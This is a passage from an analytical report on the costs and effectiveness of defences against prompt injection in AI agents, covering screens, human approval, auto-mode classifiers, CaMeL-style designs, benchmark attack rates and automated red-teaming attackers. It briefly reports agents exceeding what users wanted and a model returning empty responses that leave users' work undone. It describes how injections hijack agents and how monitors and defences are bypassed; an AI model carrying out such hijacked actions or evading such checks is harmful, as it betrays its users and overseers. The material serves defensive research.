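| Running the repair system | $0.87 | about 2,900 |

If the reports that got past the screen worked as often as the rest, screening would raise the attacker's cost per success only from $0.0003 to $0.0006.

Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on how many reports are hostile. Each hostile report that the screen stops saves an $0.87 repair run, so screening covers its own computing cost once about one report in 150 is hostile, even if the attacks would have done no damage. The project also pays $0.87 to handle an honest report, so that amount is mainly the cost of providing the service rather than defending it.

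The attacker's $0.0003 leaves out development. A week spent building the software that writes the reports would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour, or $87 for each of the 46 successes. An attacker who sent thousands of reports could greatly reduce the cost per success, though many of the reports would probably need new accounts.

The results may not apply to other agents, because a repair system is supposed to do what a stranger's report asks. An email assistant is not supposed to follow instructions in an email, so an attacker has to hijack it first, and only about one attempt in 200 succeeded against the strongest models in Gray Swan's Arena. Przymus and colleagues tested only one repair system, running a 2025 model, and counted an attack as successful before anyone had accepted the proposed change. They judged that a human developer who looked closely would stop most of the reports. But they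 did not adapt the reports to get past the screen, as a real attacker might.

### When most alarms are false

The same screen also flagged three of 100 genuine reports from one project. An error rate of 3% sounds tolerable, but what it means in practice depends on how many reports are hostile. If q is the hostile share, t the share of hostile reports that the screen catches, and f the share of honest reports that it flags, then

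share of flagged reports that are hostile = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

Nobody has measured q for bug reports, so the table tries several values, with t at 47% and f at 3%.

| Hostile share (assumed) | Hostile reports caught per 100,000 | Honest reports flagged per 100,000 | Flagged reports that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4,700 | 2,700 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 470 | 2,970 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47 | 2,997 | 1.5% |
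| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 3,000 | 0.2% |

If one report in 1,000 is an attack, a reviewer would read about 65 flagged reports to find one attack. At five minutes per report and $50 an hour, reviewing all 3,044 flagged reports would take 254 hours and cost about $12,700. Running the screen over all 100,000 reports adds $268. The total is about $276 per attack stopped, nearly all of it for staff time.

A screen that caught every hostile report would roughly double the number of attacks stopped. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.3% would reduce the review bill by about 90%. Defenders could also make each false alarm cheaper to handle, for example by letting the agent try something else before it interrupts a person.

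### Human approval

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions. This takes almost no computing, but it takes the user's time, and the user may stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They evidently look at some things more closely, because they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them for whole tasks. However, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

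Anthropic also ran a direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most developers.

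A developer who checks 100 requests a day at ten seconds each spends 17 minutes, which costs about $28 at $100 an hour. In Anthropic's test, this kind of checking missed more than six of every seven dangerous commands.

### Replacing approvals with a classifier

In auto mode, a classifier model makes most of these decisions. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. For other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the case again, reasoning about it before deciding.

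The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in a web page can't reach it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a hijacked agent might use them to get an action approved. A separate probe scans incoming text and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic accepted those misses in return for about 95% fewer false alarms.

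After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the mode's effect on token use, cost and delay as small, and in August 2026 the company stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's tokens.

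Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

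### How CaMeL works

With all these defences, the model that chooses the agent's actions still reads text written by strangers. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

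1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program, reads the channel and stores the messages. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns Bob's address.
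4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules written in code, and then either sends it or refuses.

An injection in the channel can make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The rules in step 5 are meant to stop the program from using that address. Code enforces the separation, as it does in a parameterised query.

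### What CaMeL costs

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. The table shows these results alongside those for two larger models.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 83% | 54% | 2.8 times the input tokens, 2.7 times the output tokens |
| Qwen3-max (*ToolFence*) | 66% | 43% | 13 times the delay |
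| 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 59% | 25% | 3.3 times the tokens |

The GPT-4o gap is approximate, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured the 83% themselves and took the 54% from CaMeL's published results.

Agents finish fewer tasks with CaMeL because the planning model has to write a program for data it has never seen. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the model can't write the steps in advance. Weak models also write programs that don't run. With one of the 15 open models, CaMeL had no working program in 68% of runs.

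CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on a benchmark of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Someone also had to write down exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model can't look at a result to work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job, needed once for each set of tools.

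Even for the strongest models, the tasks an agent fails because of a defense may cost more than the extra tokens. If an employee earning $50 an hour needs ten minutes to finish each failed task, a 13.4-point drop in the success rate costs about $1.12 per task attempted. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL raised token use from about 28,000 to 94,000 per task, which would add 53 cents per task at $8 per million tokens.

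### Cheaper designs

Later systems try to keep most of CaMeL's protection with smaller drawbacks. Xu and colleagues compared several on the same 15 models. Progent checks each action against permissions that the agent's own model writes. DRIFT checks actions against a plan and a list of constraints, also written by the model. CapLite, their own design, uses ordinary code to set the permissions. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite locks in every action that sends, pays or changes something, and it allows only recipients, amounts and destinations that the user stated.

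| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task | Tokens per completed task | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28,000 | 56,000 | 2,322 |
| Progent | 41% | 63,000 | 156,000 | 676 |
| DRIFT | 35% | 28,000 | 81,000 | 214 |
| CaMeL | 27% | 94,000 | 344,000 | 20 |
| CapLite | 29% | 17,000 | 59,000 | 0 |

CapLite costs hardly more per completed task than having no defence. But it completes far fewer tasks, partly because it has to ask the user whenever a needed detail appears only in outside text, such as the account number on a bill. Each question counted as a failure in the tests, so CapLite would complete more tasks for a user who is willing to answer.

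*ToolFence* is a compromise between fixing the plan in advance and having a model judge every action. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions with exact recipients and amounts, and code checks each action against the list. A model reviews only the actions that aren't on the list. On Qwen3-max, AgentDojo completion fell by two points to 64%, and a task took 10.3 seconds, compared with 81.7 with CaMeL. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, but 29% of attacks succeeded on a harder benchmark that spreads an attack over many steps of a long task. In *SecureClaw* (2026), another design that lets the agent react to what it reads completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. It let through four of 629 attacks, while CaMeL let through none.

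Other work makes CaMeL's approach less wasteful. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it, so it doesn't use tool calls and tokens on a plan that would break a rule at its last step. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, which lets an agent look at some data and then write its next program, as long as every program passes the same automatic safety check. ELBA completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

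Published overheads vary so much that a single test is a poor basis for a budget. Xu and colleagues found that DRIFT used no more tokens than an undefended agent, while *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that DRIFT took 7.3 times as long. The two tests used different models, and a defence that has to wait for one model call after another can be slow even if it uses few tokens.

### Screens and teams of agents

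CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to prepare for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs full of fallback steps, which averaged about 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Token use rose by 88%. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do undefended, the protected version completed 28% on its first try and 57% when given five tries. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which try worked, and the extra tries cost money. Attackers could still plant a fake cookie notice that led the agent to click an advertisement, since the plan already included clicking cookie notices.

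Teams of agents need a further change. When one CaMeL agent passes text from a database to another as part of an instruction, the second agent treats that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this gap to send applicants' data to an outside address, although every agent was running CaMeL. Their fix passes outside data through a separate channel that the next planning model can't read. It lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

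### Who pays the fixed costs

Dividing the defender's annual bill by the number of runs gives the cost per run:

W/R + o + ah + L/R

W/R is each run's share of the fixed work, and the other terms are overhead, false alarms and losses from attacks. If a developer spends $2 million a year on training, red-teaming and classifiers, and its model does a billion runs a year, that work costs 0.2 cents per run. A company with 100,000 runs a year would pay $20 per run for the same work, so it buys a model from a large developer and pays for a small share of the defence in the token price.

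The small company still has to decide what the agent may do, document its tools, write security rules and deal with alarms itself. If this fixed work takes ten days of a specialist's time, it costs $8,050 at RAND's rate of $805 a day. That is $1.61 per run for an agent that runs 5,000 times a year, and less than a tenth of a cent for one that runs ten million times.

Scale also helps attackers, because an attack on a widely used model can succeed against many users. An attacker can therefore afford to spend far more on developing it than on an attack that works against only one small firm. A large developer can spread its defence costs over more customers, but it faces better-funded attackers, and a single weakness can harm all of its customers. A small firm is a less rewarding target for a custom attack, but it is exposed to any attack on the model it rents and can't retrain that model in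 response.

A firm that saves money by running a small open model itself loses the developer's hosted classifiers and automatic updates. It also benefits less from designs like CaMeL, which need a planning model that can write working programs.

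## Are newer models harder to attack?

A firm that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can switch to a newer one. In 2026, switching usually gave some protection. The system cards, or safety test reports, that developers published with major models that year often show the success rate of prompt injections falling by roughly two-thirds from one generation to the next. But most of these tests used attacks that people or programs had developed against older models. When Gray Swan trained a better automated attacker for coding agents, more than half of its attempts succeeded against three of the four newest Claude models it tried.

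How long the protection lasts depends on its source. If resistance to prose attacks came with general ability, each generation would be harder to attack without extra spending on defense. If it comes from training against particular attacks, or from safeguards around the model, developers have to keep spending on it as attackers improve.

### Capable models are not always robust

In Gray Swan's 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, there was little correlation between how capable a model was and how well it withstood attack. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success across the 13 models in the Arena, so entrants broke the more capable models somewhat less often. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated.

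A correlation of −0.31 would mean that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation between models (0.31 squared is 0.096). But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which allows for a strong protective effect or a mild harmful one. Several models also share a developer, so there are fewer than 13 independent cases. Capability may therefore still help, but a buyer can't infer robustness from it, since entrants found Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's flagship models of 2025, easier to break than any other model in the Arena.

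### Successive models on the same attacks

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences. Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its competitions that transferred well between models, and it replays them against new models. The edition Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By September, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a nearly identical set of 1,810. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

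| Model | July edition | September edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
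| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The score for Anthropic's Opus line fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in one release, and the score for its Fable line fell from 6.5% with Fable 5 to 1.0% with Fable 5.1. OpenAI's progress was less even. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly any harder to attack than GPT-5.5, but the score then fell from 27.0% with Sol to 8.5% with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the other companies' models in the September edition scored between 24% and 53%. These figures stop in September, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

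The two columns are not comparable, because Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark before the September test. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in September. A score on this benchmark means little unless the reader knows which scenarios and attacks were used.

In July, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 (one in 200), 0.2% against Opus 5 (one in 500) and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol (one in 32). In September, five of about 7,100 runs succeeded against Fable 5.1, or roughly one in 1,400. If the cost per attempt is the same, hijacking Fable 5.1 costs an attacker about 45 times as much as hijacking Sol did. The September edition was harder for the models, so the true difference is, if anything, larger.

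Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons within one. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the safeguards Anthropic designed for prompt injection, but tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards. It tested other companies' models as released to the public, which may include extra protection. These differences should have favoured Anthropic's competitors, so Claude's lead is probably real.

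### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also runs its own tests on coding, computer-use and browsing agents. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new models, with 200 attempts per scenario. For the browsing tests, professional red-teamers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replays these ten times in each of 129 environments.

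The July results below show the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason at length before answering, which Anthropic calls thinking. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with its injection probes on, and browsing with auto mode, which adds its action classifier.

| Model | Coding | Coding, with probes | Computer use | Computer use, with probes | Browser | Browser, with auto mode |
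|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 8 to 13 times less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, depending on the kind of agent. Mythos 5 resisted attacks about as well as Opus 5 in coding and computer use, but attackers hijacked it in almost 30% of browser attempts. A company buying a model for a browser agent could not have predicted this from the coding score.

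A newer model is not always harder to attack. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on the coding and computer-use tests. Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on both, so it must have done somewhat worse than Mythos Preview.

### A better attacker

All these tests favour the new model in one respect, because they use attacks that worked on other models. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks from its competitions, and models that took part do worse on it because entrants tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that did not take part. That makes the comparison fairer, but every score then measures resistance to attacks developed against other models.

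In September, Anthropic published results from a stronger version of Shade for coding, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The models and the 40 scenarios were the same as for the older version.

| Model, with thinking | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
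| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose from about 2.7% to 90.9% when only the attacker changed. Anthropic regards the new test as highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it is later scored on, so 90.9% doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But the older attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios, so practice can't explain the difference between the two columns. The low scores in July were partly due to a weaker attacker.

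### When one safeguard weakens another

Opus 5's coding score against the older attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, probably because the September tests were the first to include handovers to Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable and easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 answers when Anthropic's anti-hacking classifier, a safeguard meant for a different attack, flags a request to one of the company's strongest models. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1.

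Of the Fable 5.1 requests that went to Opus 4.8, 9.77% ended in a successful injection, compared with none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also succeeded only against Opus 4.8, which took about 64% of the requests and was hijacked in nearly nine in ten of them. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 of that attacker's attempts that reached it.

Fable 5.1 may not be quite as robust as that suggests, because the requests it answered were the ones that didn't look like hacking, and they may have carried weaker attacks. But customers get the whole system, which in coding was much easier to hijack than the model alone appears to be. The browser test shows the same problem on a smaller scale: about 11% of Fable 5.1's attempts went to Opus 4.8, and they accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

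On Gray Swan's benchmark, the handovers did not make attacks more likely to succeed. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time when it answered and 0.06% when Opus 4.8 answered. Those attacks were originally developed against other models, whereas Shade had learned on earlier Claude models.

### What persistence buys

Gray Swan's benchmark includes success rates for one attempt and for 15, so it also shows how much an attacker gains by trying again. The table compares the measured rates with those expected if attempts were independent, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate for one attempt and k is the number of attempts.

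| Model and edition | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The measured figure is lower every time. Rounding can't explain the gap for Sol, but it could explain some of the gap for the Claude models, since a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and would give 2.2% in 15 attempts.

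The calculation is wrong because it applies one average rate to every scenario. Suppose attacks worked 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never in the others. The average would be 3.1% per attempt, and 15 attempts would succeed in about 20% of scenarios, both of which match Sol's results. But 100 attempts would still succeed in only 22% of scenarios. Treating attempts as independent, with the same 3.1% rate everywhere, would give 96%. The numbers in this example are invented and simplified, but any variation between scenarios makes repeated attempts succeed less often than the calculation predicts.

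Anthropic's computer-use test comes close to this extreme. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, a rate of 0.54%. All 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker needed about 13 tries per success. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed.

An older model had many more weak spots. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use worked 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, that chance would have reached 95% after 15 attempts. If that test also had 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 11 of them without safeguards and eight with safeguards.

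So the cost of repeated attempts depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who will accept any harmful action can try each possibility a few times and move on when it fails. Someone who wants a specific payment from a specific agent may need 13 attempts, or may fail however many times they try. The average cost per success, c/p, is a poor estimate for either attacker.

The benchmark also replays old attacks without revising them between the first attempt and the fifteenth, whereas a person who sees why an attack failed can improve it. OpenAI tested adaptive attacks on its "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email and other recurring work. An automated attacker revised each malicious email based on the agent's previous response, and none of its 2,638 attempts worked. In another test, OpenAI sent 500 emails to each of 100 simulated agents. A third of the emails were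 attacks, and none succeeded.

These results are impressive, and the second test matters because a real inbox accumulates attacks over months. But the 16,600 attack emails were not all separate tests, because once an agent has resisted dozens of similar emails, another hundred add little information. If each agent counts as one trial, zero failures in 100 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Human red-teamers working for OpenAI found attacks that worked on dots, usually after a lot of preparation and against users who had given the agent very loose instructions. OpenAI then tightened its rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation, which stopped the attacks in the scenarios it retested.

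### How far to trust the developers' figures

Developers choose which tests to publish, and mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used thinking for the Claude 5 models. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded 0.39% of the time in computer use. The September figure, with the correct setting, was 3.57%, about nine times as high.

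OpenAI's internal results don't always agree with Gray Swan's either. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Gray Swan's benchmark ranks the three in the opposite order, by a wide margin. OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, whereas Gray Swan's came from its public competitions. Both orders could be right, but a company choosing between Sol and Luna would favor Luna based on OpenAI's results and Sol based on Gray Swan's.

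Some outside evidence supports the general picture. In the live bounty on Sonnet 5, human experts broke Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 at the same low rate, and GPT-5.5 about 16 times as often. On the benchmark, the two Claude models were also nearly equal and much harder to break than GPT-5.5, though the gap was smaller. Gray Swan ran both tests, so the agreement is between methods more than between independent testers.

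Reco, which sells security for business software, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores, but the models responded differently. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong and declined. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which stops the attack but leaves the user's work undone. Fable 5's empty responses probably came from the classifiers around it.

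### Training explains most of the improvement

General capability, training aimed at attacks, and safeguards around the model could each have made the newer models harder to hijack. The evidence suggests that training was the main cause of the improvement in the models themselves, with some help from capability. In browser agents, most of the improvement came from safeguards.

Sonnet 5 is the best argument against capability as the main cause. Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper, less capable line, yet Sonnet 5 was at least as hard to attack as Opus 5 in the July coding test, where attacks succeeded 0.31% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded about a third as often against Sonnet 5 as against Fable 5.1, and less than a quarter as often as against Opus 5, although handovers to Opus 4.8 inflated the rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. In July's browser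 test, attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5, a far more capable model, as against Sonnet 5.

OpenAI's results come closer to a controlled comparison. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, performs about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks, but it went through the same kinds of training as Astra. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the time. These figures exaggerate the change, because an attacker model had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Still, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so GPT-6 Sol had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI also reports substantial gains against prompt injection.

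OpenAI uses GPT-Red to search for attacks, then trains the new model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. In the company's own tests, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two measures differ, but the larger drop in OpenAI's tests is consistent with training helping most against the kind of attacker that supplied the training examples.

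The case that training made Claude more robust relies more on inference. Anthropic's system cards measure the improvement but don't isolate its cause, and Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 as well as newer. Still, the uneven results suggest that training contributed. General ability would presumably help as much in a browser as in a code editor, but Mythos 5 was robust in only one of them.

Capability may still make such training more effective. The models within each OpenAI generation are trained similarly and differ mainly in ability, and the more capable ones usually did better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Terra, and Terra better than Luna. On the biology jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. But on OpenAI's internal injection test, the GPT-5.6 models ranked in the reverse order.

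Comparing the same model with and without thinking is another check, because thinking makes a model more capable without changing its training. The effect is inconsistent. With thinking, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding (7.0% against 17.4%) but more often in the browser (31.5% against 17.8%). The stronger Shade attacker succeeded half as often against Sonnet 5 with thinking, but slightly more often against Opus 5.

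Anthropic left its injection safeguards off for Gray Swan's benchmark, so they can't explain Claude's gains there. GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on, so they may account for part of its improvement. When Anthropic measured its safeguards separately, probes made little difference in computer use. In coding, they cut the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 by four-fifths, so each success took about five attempts instead of one. Even so, 200 attempts were enough to break every scenario.

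In the July test, auto mode cut the success rate of browser attacks to 0.08% or less for every model, whether the rate without it had been 1% or 30%. But the red-teamers had written those attacks against Opus 4.7 rather than against auto mode, and Nasr and colleagues found that most defences with near-zero scores on such tests failed once attackers adapted to them. If auto mode's results held up against adaptive attacks, the choice of model would hardly matter for a browser agent. In September, Willison (2026) pointed to a reported break of auto mode in Claude Code running Opus 5. That break was in coding, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's zero in the browser, but it is a reason to test auto mode against adaptive attacks in both settings.

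## Does better AI also make attacking cheaper?

When Gray Swan retrained its automated attacker, the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%, although Opus 5 had not changed. Progress in AI improves both the models that write attacks and the models that resist them, so the cost of a successful attack depends on which improve faster.

### The gap between attacker and target

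In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to help. Each attacker then had up to 25 tries to get the target to answer each of 50 forbidden requests. They compared the models' general ability using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

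Models with higher exam scores were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)):

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They used the formula to forecast how well human red-teamers would do against future models, assuming a human would score 89.8% on the exam. The table shows the formula's results for a few cases.

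| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 89.8% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 95% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 31% |

If the attacker and the target improve equally, the attack success rate stays the same. A person attacking without AI succeeds less often as targets improve. A model that nobody updates becomes easier to attack as stronger open models appear, so Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

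The forecast for humans is the weakest part of the study, because people learn from one target to the next and an exam score doesn't measure how persuasive they are. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training.

In Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, by contrast, capability and robustness were barely related. The two findings can both be true if capability's effect on robustness is clear only when models differ widely in capability. Panfilov and colleagues tested such a range, including models with as few as a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Among leading models of similar capability, differences in how much developers spend on safeguards could easily hide the effect.

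### What more computing buys each side

An older study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), directly compared how much computing power attackers and defenders use. It mostly tested small classifiers, for jobs such as spotting spam. Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it harder to fool. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

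Training on attacks helped much more, cutting the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. But at every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computing used for this training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computing than attack.

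As an invented example, suppose the attacker's spending rose by 50% each time the defender's doubled. After ten doublings, the defender would be spending about 1,000 times as much as at the start, and the attacker about 58 times as much. The defender might still be better off, because it trains the model once, while the attacker in this study had to spend again on each message it altered. The main attack needed access to the model's internals and added short strings of tokens rather than readable prose, so the result is only a rough guide to prose attacks.

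By 2026 OpenAI was doing this kind of training on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's automated attacker, which learns by playing against other models. The attacker places text in something the defending model will read, such as a file or a search result, and can test drafts before submitting a final version. It is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing its original task. As each improves, the other trains against a stronger opponent. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards.

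Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's Arena. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without this training, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either, and did better still with more computing power. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

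In a separate test, an attacker that revised its text after each reply succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries for unconnected attempts. The difference grew with the number of queries.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal system, so outsiders can't use it. GPT-Red also had information that an outside attacker would lack, in some cases including the defender's full record of actions and the probability it assigned to each token. But GPT-5.5's result suggests that a general-purpose model can already replace much of the skill of a human red-teamer, if the attacker can get it to help.

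### Longer reasoning as a defence

A defender can also use more computing power while the model is answering. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let the models reason for longer without training them against the attacks. Success rates fell for many kinds of attack, often towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

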